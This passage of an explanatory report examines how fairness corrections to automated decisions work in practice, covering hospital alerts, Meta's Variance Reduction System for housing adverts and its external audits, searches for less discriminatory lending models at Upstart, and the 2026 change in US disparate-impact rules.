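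As in the invented hiring pool, keeping the total number of alerts constant means moving some from one group to another, so nurses would call fewer patients from the groups whose patients the models had missed least often.

The false negative rate suits the purpose, because patients the system misses don't get the help an alert would bring. A correction based on this measure is also more likely to last than Amsterdam's. The rate counts only people who turn out to need care, so by Asiaee and Aryan's theorem the correction would still hold if asthma attacks became more or less common in any group. It might not hold if doctors changed how they record symptoms, or if the mix of people coming to the hospital changed.

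The hospitals would have to check this with patients treated after the change, and HIMSS reports no such follow-up. Hospitals can't assume that staff would notice a failure. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

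Hospitals learn about many of the patients a model missed, because someone who has an asthma attack will often come to the emergency department whether or not the model raised an alert. A welfare office, by contrast, may never discover an error in an unflagged application. A health system can therefore use its own records to compare groups. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* used two years of data from an academic medical centre in this way to assess bias from a model in use.

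But a useful alert can change the outcome the hospital is trying to measure. If a nurse calls a patient after an alert and prevents a readmission, the alert will look like a false alarm. If these calls help English speakers more than others, patients who speak other languages will make up more of the remaining readmissions among patients with alerts. The model's false negative rate would then look lower for speakers of other languages, even though they had benefited less. To find out whether the new thresholds helped, a hospital would have to compare readmissions in each language group with those of similar patients under the old thresholds, and record who received a call as well as who triggered an alert.

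## Whether meeting a fairness target helps the people concerned

A hospital can equalise its false negative rates and still not know whether its patients are better off. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, faced the same problem on a much larger scale. In 2023 it added a bias mitigation layer to its delivery of US housing adverts under a legal settlement that set numerical targets, and an outside reviewer found that the layer met them. Independent researchers then ran their own adverts with and without the layer, and found that fewer people saw the adverts when it was on.

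The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in housing and housing adverts. It was the department's first case challenging algorithmic bias under that law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* lists three practices the government challenged. Meta encouraged advertisers to include or exclude people by protected characteristics, it offered a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and it used algorithms to choose which members of the targeted audience would see an advert. Because of the third practice, a landlord's advert could go mostly to one group even if the landlord chose a neutral audience.

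Meta settled at once. According to the Justice Department's summary of the case, the company paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act, stopped using the customer-matching tool for housing adverts, and agreed to build a system to correct their delivery. Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, announced the launch of this Variance Reduction System (VRS) for housing adverts in January 2023 and its extension to American employment and credit adverts that October. The settlement did not require the extension.

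### Eligible and delivered audiences

VRS compares the people who could have seen an advert with the people who did. An advert's eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any advert on Meta in the previous 30 days. An impression is one showing of an advert to one person. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the advert impressions that the eligible audience received in those 30 days, and its delivery ratio is its share of the impressions of this advert.

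The variance, which here has nothing to do with the statistical term, is half the sum of the differences, ignoring plus and minus signs:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Here is an invented example for race, using Meta's four categories:

| | Black | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible ratio | 20% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Delivery ratio | 12% | 16% | 62% | 10% |
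| Difference (percentage points) | 8 | 4 | 12 | 0 |

The differences add up to 24 points, and the variance is half of that, 12%. This is the smallest share of impressions that would have to move for the two rows to match, with 8% going from white users to Black users and 4% from white users to Hispanic users.

Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues at Meta (2023) relate impression variance to two standard fairness measures in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, an account of their own system. If fitting the advertiser's criteria makes someone qualified to see the advert, zero variance amounts to equal opportunity. If the criteria are only a rough guess at who might be interested, zero variance is closer to equal selection rates.

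In either case, the advertiser's choice of audience sets the baseline. As with LinkedIn's reordered lists, the layer reproduces the mix of its starting pool, so an advert aimed at a mostly white town can go mostly to white people and have no variance. The baseline also gives more weight to heavy users of Meta's apps. If equal numbers of men and women fit the criteria but the men see twice as many adverts, the eligible ratio is two-thirds male.

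### How the controller changes bids

When a Facebook or Instagram user is about to reach a space for an advert, Meta holds an auction among the adverts that could fill it. Each advert's total bid is the advertiser's bid plus a quality score, and the highest total wins. Meta normally sets the advertiser's bid, within a budget the advertiser chooses. VRS multiplies that bid. If an advert for a flat has a bid of 8 and a quality score of 2, its total is 10. To beat a leading rival with a total of 12, it needs a multiplier above 1.25.

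A program called a controller decides when to apply the multiplier. Meta trained one controller for sex and another for race. Each receives two inputs: which groups have so far had too few or too many impressions of the advert, and a numerical summary of the user's activity on Meta's apps. Neither input includes the user's own sex or race. To work, the controller has to learn which patterns of activity are common in which group, so VRS depends on proxies for sex and race to correct the delivery.

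The engineers trained the controllers by rerunning old auctions with randomly adjusted bids. After each batch of impressions, a controller received a score equal to the number that had gone to groups with too few impressions minus the number that had gone to groups with too many. Because each score covered a whole batch, the controller had to estimate from many scores how much each kind of user had contributed.

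If both controllers indicate a higher bid, VRS multiplies the bid by a fixed factor large enough to take the advert to the top of the auction about 40% of the time. If their outputs differ, VRS leaves the bid unchanged. Timmaraju and colleagues also tested a version that lowers the bid whenever the first version would leave it unchanged, usually by enough to send the advert to the bottom.

In a two-week A/B test, the version that only raised bids cut the share of housing adverts with a variance above 10% by 54% for sex and 30% for race. The version that also lowered bids cut it by 76% for sex and 54% for race, compared with 92% and 68% in simulation. These are relative reductions, so if 40% of adverts had been over the limit for race, a 54% cut would have left about 18%.

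The more successful version therefore works partly by withholding adverts from people. Timmaraju and colleagues do not report how many people saw the adverts in either version, or what the advertisers paid.

### Privacy noise

Users tell Meta their sex, but Meta estimates their race from surnames and postcodes, a method whose errors can shrink or inflate a measured gap. Meta counts impressions in batches and adds a random number to each group's count in every batch, a form of differential privacy, so that no one can recover an individual's estimated race.

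The noise matters most for adverts with few impressions, because random errors partly cancel as batches add up. Suppose each batch has 100 impressions and the noise in a group's count is typically about 10. After one batch, the error is about 10% of impressions, as large as the variance VRS is supposed to detect. After 25 batches, the typical error is only about 50 (10 × √25), which is 2% of 2,500 impressions.

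Meta's published descriptions omit the real batch size and the strength of the privacy guarantee. Its critics write that the reviewer did not receive these details either, although the reviewer's report refers to an agreement that defines the privacy settings.

### The targets and the reviewer

The settlement sets the minimum share of adverts, called coverage, whose variance must be within 10%, and another minimum for 5%, so not every advert has to have a low variance. The Justice Department and Meta agreed on these targets in January 2023 and phased them in over that year. Every four months, Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays and that the department accepted, checks whether Meta has met them. The table gives the full targets and the results for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

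| | Required, adverts with 300 or more impressions | Achieved | Required, adverts with 1,000 or more impressions | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance within 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, within 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, within 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target with a few points to spare. Guidehouse recalculated the figures from totals that Meta supplied for each advert, and its results matched Meta's exactly. It also created artificial data to test the method, and found that the results were sensitive to the confidence level a race estimate must reach before Meta assigns someone to a group. Meta also leaves some impressions out of the count, for instance when it doesn't know a user's postcode. Guidehouse judged the method reasonable and calculated that the missing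 impressions and some undersized samples could not have changed whether Meta met the targets.

This is good evidence that Meta did its calculations correctly. It is much weaker evidence about who saw the adverts, because Guidehouse ran no adverts of its own and could do little to check the totals it received. Guidehouse also had no information about what advertisers paid.

### Thirty-six pairs of adverts

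Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) filled part of this gap in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* by buying adverts as any customer could. They ran each advert twice, with and without VRS, and compared the results.

The researchers could not use real housing adverts, because Meta requires advertisers to label them as housing and may reject any without the label. Instead, they switched VRS on by labelling other adverts as housing. One was for a hair product, which they expected Meta to show mainly to Black women, and another was for golf, which they expected it to show mainly to white men. The other four were for two universities, an insurance product and a financial product. Combining the six adverts with two characteristics (race and sex) and three audiences gave 36 pairs.

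Each audience came from North Carolina's voter records, which give people's race and sex. It contained 7,500 people from each of four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Meta tells advertisers where people saw an advert but not their race. For the race pairs, Imana and colleagues therefore took only Black voters from some parts of the state and only white voters from the rest, so that they could infer people's race from their location. Each copy of an advert had a budget of $20, ran for 24 hours and received about 1,500 impressions on average.

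The race variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs without VRS and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 where it was below 5%. The sex results are less informative about the effect of VRS, because the variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without it.

Meta doesn't disclose the eligible ratio, so Imana and colleagues estimated it as the average delivery ratio of the adverts that ran with VRS. This is partly circular, since those adverts were bound to be close to their own average. But a separate check supports the estimate. Of the people on the uploaded lists whom Meta could match to an account, about 43% were Black, and Black users received 42% of the impressions with VRS. VRS therefore seems to do what the settlement requires, at least for adverts labelled as housing.

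With VRS, the number of different people who saw an advert fell by 9.8% on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. These are nearly the same finding, because each advert had a fixed budget. If $20 reaches 9.8% fewer people, the cost per person rises by about 11%.

The two copies of an advert went to different people to keep the copies from bidding against each other, so they also faced different rivals in the auctions. This could have distorted the result for any single pair, but it is less likely to explain an average over 36 pairs. A bigger problem would be if Meta treats adverts labelled as housing differently in some other way, because the measured effect of VRS would then include the effect of that treatment. The adverts also had small budgets, and a landlord spending thousands of dollars might see a larger or smaller loss.

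### Job and credit adverts

Imana and colleagues also labelled the hair-product advert as an employment advert and as a credit advert, which should switch on the same system. The share of impressions that went to Black users depended heavily on the label:

| Label | Share of impressions to Black users | Approximate variance |
|---|---|---|
| None (no VRS) | 60–65% | 18–23% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% | 13–18% |
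| Housing | 43–44% | 1–2% |

The variances in the table are based on an eligible ratio of 42% for Black users. The voluntary version narrowed the gap a little but left it above 10% in every run. Meta has no legal targets for these adverts, and Imana and colleagues conclude that it applies looser targets. The evidence is limited because it comes from one advert, for neither a job nor a loan, shown to three audiences. But the same advert was well within the limit when it carried the housing label, so VRS was able to correct the gap.

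### What the target leaves out

Imana and colleagues identify three ways Meta can meet the settlement's target, even for housing, without helping the people the target is meant to protect.

The target counts impressions, regardless of how many people received them. In one example, Meta shows an advert for a flat once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Men and women each receive half the impressions, so the variance is zero if the eligible audience is also half men and half women. Yet 100 men know about the flat and only one woman does. Measuring reach, the number of different people who see an advert, would reveal this difference.

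Every advert also counts equally, whether it had 1,000 impressions or a million. The settlement lets 19% of adverts with 1,000 or more impressions exceed the 10% limit for race, and does not specify which. Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political adverts from Meta's public library, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The 19% of adverts with the most impressions accounted for 79% of that total. If Meta exempted those, it could meet the target while correcting only about a fifth of impressions, whereas exempting 19% of adverts at random would leave out 19% of impressions.

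Imana and colleagues have no evidence that Meta does this, and they assume that housing adverts vary in size as much as political ones. Guidehouse's figures are weak evidence in Meta's favour. Coverage for race was 85.5% among adverts with at least 1,000 impressions and 83.8% when smaller ones were included, so coverage was lower for the smaller adverts. These figures don't show coverage for adverts with a million impressions, which would be the ones worth exempting. Guidehouse could check by reporting coverage separately for small and large adverts, as Imana and colleagues recommend.

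The last gap is levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off, with no gain to the other. The settlement has no rule against reducing the total number of impressions. Suppose an eligible audience is half white and half Black, and each person who sees an advert sees it once:

| | White people reached | Black people reached | Total | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
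| No correction | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Impressions moved | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 0% |
| Some impressions lost | 450 | 450 | 900 | 0% |
| Levelled down | 400 | 400 | 800 | 0% |
| Both groups lose | 350 | 350 | 700 | 0% |

All four corrections get a perfect score, but only the first two increase the number of Black people who learn about the flat. The last two just mean that fewer white people, or fewer people in every group, hear about it.

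The table also shows that a fall of about 10% in total reach, which is what Imana and colleagues measured, does not prove levelling down. In the third row, total reach falls by the same amount, but 50 more Black people see the advert. Distinguishing between the rows requires the reach for each group, which Imana and colleagues report only for the hair-product advert. With VRS, both groups lost reach in four of that advert's six pairs (one of the three for race and all three for sex). In another pair, one group lost heavily and the other did not gain enough to offset this. These counts come from a corrected version of the paper, because the original miscalculated the figures for men.

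Meta had been showing this advert mainly to Black people and women, so VRS was cutting their share. The more important case is a housing advert that goes mainly to white people, where the correction is meant to show it to more Black people. The golf advert would have been closer to that case, but without its group figures, the experiment shows only that levelling down happens under VRS, not how often it happens to the people the Fair Housing Act was written to protect.

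*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a guide for lawyers and regulators based on the same research, adds that VRS covers only race and sex, and treats them separately. For example, if 40 of 100 impressions went to Black men, 40 to white women, 10 to Black women and 10 to white men, each race and each sex would get half, but Black women would get only a tenth. The housing law also covers disability, religion, national origin and family status, none of which VRS measures.

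### Splitting the budget

The loss of reach might be acceptable if no correction could avoid it. Imana and colleagues tested whether a very simple alternative could. They split an advert's $20 budget into four separate $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign under VRS, again in 36 pairs.

In the vast majority of pairs, splitting the budget reached more people in every group measured, at a lower cost per person. One likely reason is that each campaign could bid for the cheapest viewers in its own group, whereas VRS pays extra to win particular auctions and is designed to lose others. Advertisers can also understand a split budget, but VRS doesn't show them how it has changed their bids.

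Equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences. If reaching 1,000 women costs $10 and reaching 1,000 men costs $5, spending $5 on each group will reach 500 women and 1,000 men. Imana and colleagues acknowledge this and do not offer the method as a finished solution. They list variance as one of their comparisons but report results for reach and cost, so it is unclear whether the split campaigns would have met the settlement's targets.

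Putting the method into practice would be harder than testing it. Most advertisers don't know the race of the people they want to reach, and Austin confirms that Meta forbids housing advertisers to target by sex, age or postcode, so Meta would have to split the budgets itself. Imana and colleagues think it could do so with the race estimates it already makes. But VRS uses those estimates only to count impressions in aggregate, whereas a split budget would require Meta to sort individual users by estimated race before assigning them to a campaign. Sorting users this way comes close to one of the practices the government sued over, even if the purpose is the opposite, and the legal objection to setting different thresholds for different groups would apply too.

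A more modest reform would keep VRS but prevent it from reducing an advert's total impressions. Imana and colleagues suggest this, and also that Meta bear some of the cost, for example by changing how it prices these adverts. Either change would remove some of the incentive to withhold adverts. Meta could go further and let people turn off its guesses about relevance when it chooses which housing, job and credit adverts to show them.

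### Why people cannot review each advert

In hiring or child welfare, an organisation can either correct the software or have someone check its decisions, but checking is hardly practical for advert delivery. Guidehouse cites about 200 million daily users of Facebook in the United States and Canada. If each of them set off just one auction a day that included a housing advert, reviewers would have to decide on each one before the user scrolled past. At five seconds per decision, the work would occupy about 35,000 people for eight hours a day.

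Even with enough time, a reviewer could not detect discrimination from a single advert impression. A recruiter who reads a rejected application may find a mistake in it, but showing one man an advert for a flat is not discrimination. The pattern appears only when somebody adds up thousands of impressions by group. The reviewer would therefore need the same running totals that VRS uses, and would be doing the controller's job more slowly.

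People can still set the system's targets and check whether it meets them. Justice Department lawyers negotiated the targets, Guidehouse checked the totals, and Imana and colleagues bought adverts to test the results. The published tests compare VRS with uncorrected delivery, so they can't show whether it does better than any form of human review. They do show that the people who set the targets determined much of what VRS achieved.

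### After the oversight period

Under the original terms, the settlement and the court's oversight would have lapsed at the end of 2022 if the two sides had not agreed on targets. Their agreement in January 2023 extended both to 27 June 2026.

Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced whether the settlement ended on that date, whether the parties extended it, or whether VRS is still running. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the court record, last updated in November 2025, shows no filings after January 2023, so it contains no request to end the oversight early or extend it. Meta added progress updates to Austin's announcement, the latest in December 2023.

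If the settlement ended on schedule, it no longer obliges Meta to meet the targets or submit figures to a reviewer. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but the government would have to prove a violation of the Act itself, not just a missed target. Meta may have kept the system unchanged, since it is already built and returning to the old delivery could bring another lawsuit. Meta could also have loosened the limits, which an outsider would struggle to notice without repeating the paired adverts. The employment and credit tests are the closest evidence of how VRS performs without a court-enforced target, and in those tests the race gap stayed above 10%.

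## How much accuracy a lender should give up for smaller gaps

American lenders have tested their models for discrimination for decades without a numerical target like Meta's. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers all lending, and the Fair Housing Act covers mortgages. Until 2026, federal regulators read both as forbidding disparate impact. As with hiring tests, a lender whose model approved one group less often had to show that the model served a legitimate business need, such as predicting who would repay. Even then, the lender could be breaking the law if another model would meet that need with a smaller gap. Lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory alternative.

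For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair lending laws described a dedicated fair lending team. At many lenders, only this team has data on customers' race, which it usually has to estimate. Like a bias layer, the team measures gaps from outside the decision model, but it usually responds by having the model replaced with a fairer one. The new model applies one rule to every applicant, so it avoids the legal objection to separate thresholds for different groups.

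### How the search works

A search for a less discriminatory model can succeed because models that predict about equally well can approve different people. Developers can often build many such models by varying the inputs or settings and retraining. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes also comparing different types of model, using mortgages as its example.

Suppose a lender has 8,000 white and 2,000 Black applicants and enough money for 5,700 loans. It measures accuracy by taking one past borrower who repaid and one who defaulted, both at random, and checking how often the model rates the first as safer. (Guessing would score 50%. Engineers call this measure AUC, the area under the curve.) The lender trains hundreds of candidates, including these four:

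| Model | Accuracy | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 80.0% | 4,800 (60.0%) | 900 (45.0%) | 0.75 |
| A | 80.0% | 4,740 (59.3%) | 960 (48.0%) | 0.81 |
| B | 79.4% | 4,680 (58.5%) | 1,020 (51.0%) | 0.87 |
| C | 77.9% | 4,620 (57.8%) | 1,080 (54.0%) | 0.94 |
| D | 78.9% | 4,760 (59.5%) | 940 (47.0%) | 0.79 |

The lender can discard D, because A and B are both more accurate and have higher approval ratios. It can also discard its current model, because A is just as accurate and has a smaller gap. The choice between A, B and C depends on how much accuracy the lender will give up. A lender that accepts no loss will pick A, and one that accepts a loss of up to one percentage point will pick B. Each step from A to B to C approves 60 more Black applicants and 60 fewer white ones.

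A lender can tell little about cost from a loss of 0.6 points. If B raised the share of loans that default from 5.0% to 5.2%, the lender would have about 11 more defaults. At a loss of $5,000 each, B would cost about $55,000.

The law has never settled how large a loss is acceptable. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) reports that in employment cases some courts have asked for an "equally effective" alternative, while the EEOC suggested "comparably effective". The first wording seems to allow only A, and the second might allow B. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three rules that lenders use. An alternative may have to perform within one or two percentage points of the current model, fall within its margin of statistical error, or do better than an earlier version of the lender's system. Under the last rule, even C would pass if the previous model had scored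 77%.

Most of the people Black and colleagues interviewed described a crude search for a fairer model, with the lender removing one input at a time and retraining. A few described training thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest within 1–2% of the best performance. Either way, business executives decide whether to use the result, and many accept almost no loss of accuracy. One interviewee had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful.

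Another pointed out that lenders let a model deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, and asked why they wouldn't accept the same loss to reduce a gap. It's a good question, but the two losses aren't quite equivalent. Lenders tolerate deterioration partly because rebuilding a model is expensive, and a fairer model that starts out less accurate will also deteriorate from there.

### What a search can prove

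*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method that can show, within limits, that no fairer model exists, which training thousands of candidates cannot do. The method searches linear models, which add up weighted inputs and approve everyone above a threshold. In the paper's tests, it looked for the smallest gap between groups in the share of good borrowers refused, while holding both overall error rates to the current model's level. If the search runs to completion, it returns the fairest linear model for that dataset or proves that none meets the conditions.

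Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits on three public datasets and found a fairer model every time, although they let error rates rise by half a point when the current model was a more complex type. In one audit, the gap between applicants with short credit histories and everyone else fell from 13.9 to 3.3 percentage points. When they tested the fairer models on fresh data, the improvement held in 15 of the 18 audits.

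Some of the results look too good. In one audit on a dataset of only 1,000 people, the current model refused 36.2% of good borrowers and the alternative refused none. The search used about 200 of those people, with 56 inputs for each, and had probably fitted their peculiarities. The current model lacked that advantage because it was trained on other records.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, describe an extreme form this problem could take in court. By the time someone sues, the lender's actual applicants are known, so a rival model can be built to fit them. It could approve only the people who repaid in the lender's old data and every recent applicant. This rule would be perfectly accurate on the old data and have no gap among the recent applicants, but it would be useless for anyone who applied later. Laufer and colleagues conclude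 that a court cannot decide from figures alone whether an alternative was available. It also has to judge whether the alternative would probably work on new applicants, for example by asking whether it is much more complicated than the lender's model.

They also prove that finding a fairer model without losing accuracy is, in general, too hard for any known efficient method. The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't excuse a lender from looking. In their experiments, randomly generating other models of the same type sometimes reduced the gap on fresh data without losing accuracy. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether an alternative exists, but it counts only models that are at least as accurate for both groups, so it doesn't address how much accuracy to give up.

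### The search at Upstart

Upstart runs an online platform whose model approves and prices consumer loans for banks and investors. In 2020, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center objected to the model's use of applicants' education, which they feared would disadvantage people who attended historically Black colleges. The two groups and Upstart agreed to appoint Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, as an independent monitor. The firm's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021) describes the first tests, and further reports with the same title followed in 2022 and 2024.

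Before the monitor ran its tests, Upstart had switched from grouping colleges by their students' average entrance-exam scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It had also adjusted the figures so that colleges with mostly minority students did not rank lower on average. The monitor tested only the changed model, so its results don't show whether the changes helped.

Relman Colfax found no evidence that any single input acted mainly as a stand-in for race, national origin, sex or age, but could not rule out that combinations of inputs did. It then compared approval rates among early 2021 applicants and treated a ratio below 0.90 as low enough to justify a search, a stricter test than the four-fifths rule. Only the ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.90. No group's loan prices differed enough to cross the monitor's separate pricing threshold.

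The real approval gap may have been larger than the monitor estimated, because its method counts each person partly in several racial groups. McCartan and colleagues found that this method badly understated a gap among North Carolina voters. Upstart called such gaps "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. Even if that is true, Upstart may have been able to use a fairer model.

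To find out, the monitor tried many combinations of inputs and settings. It measured each candidate by Upstart's own error score, on which lower is better, and focused on two:

| Change from the current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Number of applicants taking a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

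Both models raised approval rates for Black applicants, and Model 4 brought every group's ratio to at least 0.90. Upstart earns a fee for each loan, so it would have gained directly from either model while its partners lost. The profit estimates assume that the current model's predictions are exactly right, which the monitor knew to be false. They also leave out people the model wrongly refused in the past, since nobody knows whether those people would have repaid.

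The monitor calculated that the current model's average error would typically vary by about 10 points from one set of test data to another, and proposed accepting any fairer model whose average error fell within that range. Model 2 qualified, but Model 4 did not.

Upstart objected that this was the wrong comparison, and an invented example shows why. Suppose both models predict the same five batches of loans:

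| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 | Batch 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model's error | 90 | 100 | 110 | 95 | 105 | 100 |
| Alternative's error | 93 | 103 | 113 | 98 | 108 | 103 |

The current model's average has a standard error of about 3.5, so the alternative is within the monitor's range. But the alternative did worse on every batch, so Upstart's batch-by-batch comparison would show a real difference.

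Upstart seems right about the statistics. The monitor replied, also correctly, that a real difference can still be too small to matter to the business, but the monitor's range doesn't measure that. The range shrinks as the lender tests on more data. The monitor estimated that it would have been about 5 points instead of 10 if calculated from Upstart's larger number of test batches. A lender that tests more thoroughly would therefore have to give up less accuracy, even if each point cost it the same amount of money. A limit stated in money would be easier to defend.

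The monitor had some evidence that small differences shrink once models are in use. It trained a simplified version of the model and a fairer alternative on older loans. The alternative was 8.9 points worse than the simplified model on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. However, the monitor had used data that included the 2019 loans to choose which inputs to remove, which may have helped the alternative.

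Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished, so it never used Model 2. By 2024 it had adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search, but it refused to accept the proposed loss of accuracy. Relman Colfax warned that testing could become "window-dressing" if a lender insists that a fairer model perform as well as its current one. Such a lender may "rarely if ever" adopt a fairer model, because developers have already tuned the current one to score as well as possible on the chosen measure.

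Upstart says its own method can reduce gaps substantially, but the monitor did not check the results. In this method, a second model checks for disparities and feeds them back to the first during training. Upstart mostly reserves it for ratios below 0.80. The reports are good evidence that a search can find a fairer model with a modest estimated loss of accuracy, but they don't show that any borrower benefited from one.

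### Loan officers and automated lenders

Black applicants would not necessarily do better with a loan officer, despite Upstart's gap. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) compared the interest rates American lenders charged on mortgages. Government-sponsored companies guarantee lenders against default on many of these loans, and charge for that risk based on the borrower's credit score and the loan's size relative to the home's value. Rate differences between borrowers who match on both should therefore not reflect default risk.

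Black and Latino borrowers still paid more, at a total cost that Bartlett and colleagues estimate at over $450 million a year across the mortgages they studied. Online lenders that used algorithms had gaps similar to those of other lenders on loans guaranteed by these companies, but smaller gaps on some mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration. An earlier version of the paper reported that algorithmic lenders discriminated about 40% less than face-to-face ones. The published results do not support that figure as a general rule. Software removes a loan officer's prejudice, but a lender can still program it to charge more to people who are less likely to shop around.

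*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer benefit from automation in the Paycheck Protection Program, through which private lenders made government-guaranteed loans to small firms during the pandemic. Black-owned firms got their loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in places with more racial hostility. This pattern could reflect differences in which firms applied to which lenders, but the study also found that traditional banks lent more to Black-owned firms after automating their own processing.

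Automation helped partly by removing human judgement and partly by making small loans cheaper to process. The lenders bore no credit risk, so they did not need to predict who would repay and never had to choose between accuracy and a smaller gap. The result may not apply to ordinary loans, where a model's predictions can themselves create a gap.

Both studies compare lending by people with lending by software, so neither tested a bias layer. The search at Upstart compares one piece of software with another. If loan officers had an approval ratio of 0.70 in the invented example, switching to the current model would raise it to 0.75, and switching from that to model B would raise it to 0.87. Only the second gain would come from the search. A lender that cites studies like Howell and colleagues' to defend its software has shown at most the first gain, which comes from replacing loan officers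 with software.

### The law in late 2026

The federal government has withdrawn much of the pressure to search. In April 2025 an executive order told agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. The rule, effective from 21 July 2026, reversed a position that had been in the regulations since 1977. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

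The rule does not settle what the Act means. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the Act as covering disparate impact, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's new reading. The Fair Housing Act and state laws are unchanged, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). A mortgage lender can therefore still be liable for disparate impact under federal law, but the liability of a company that makes personal loans, as Upstart's partners do, depends much more on state law.

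The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders offer better terms to disadvantaged groups. During its dispute with the monitor, Upstart had proposed a programme with lower rates for applicants from certain neighbourhoods, but neither the monitor nor the two advocacy groups endorsed it.

Some states still enforce the older approach. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that no court tested. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), Earnest failed to test its models for disparate impact. The state also alleged that one input, the average default rate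 at an applicant's college, penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and that a separate rule automatically rejected people because of their immigration status.

The state also alleged that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary decisions by staff. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* adds that underwriters could override the models without proper controls. Earnest agreed to drop the college default rate and the immigration rule, adopt written policies and report regularly to the state.

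### Why a lender would still search

The people Black and colleagues interviewed said they tested mainly because regulators examined them. One said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review", and worried more about a bad examination than about a lawsuit. Federal examiners can inspect a lender without waiting for a complaint, which matters because a rejected applicant can't know that a fairer model existed. The interviews took place before the 2026 rule. If federal examiners stop asking for searches, the threat of a state investigation will probably affect most lenders less than routine examinations did.

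In the invented example, model B costs the lender $55,000 and model A costs nothing. Suppose keeping the current model carries a 5% chance of a penalty as large as Earnest's, and switching to B would remove that risk. The expected penalty is $125,000, so B is worth adopting. If the chance falls to 1%, the expected penalty is $25,000, and the lender saves money by keeping the current model and its gap.

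The lender would still have a financial reason to adopt A, which removes part of the gap at no extra cost, but only if it had already paid for the search that found A. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing when the law doesn't require it could increase a company's legal risk, presumably because the results would show that the company knew about the gap. A personal lender that operates only in states without strict rules now has little reason to search for a model like A.

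## Whether these layers work on language models that judge people

A lender's scoring model turns a fixed list of inputs into one number, so a developer can drop an input or move a threshold and measure what changes. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads a whole résumé or claim as text, together with a written request called a prompt, and writes an answer. Many companies rent these models over the internet and can change only the text that goes in or check the answer that comes out. A company has to run the model itself to edit its internal calculations.

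The evidence on all of these layers comes from experiments in which researchers sent invented or adapted applications to a model and compared the answers. None of the studies reported here followed real applicants through a working system.

### Why there is little to put a threshold on

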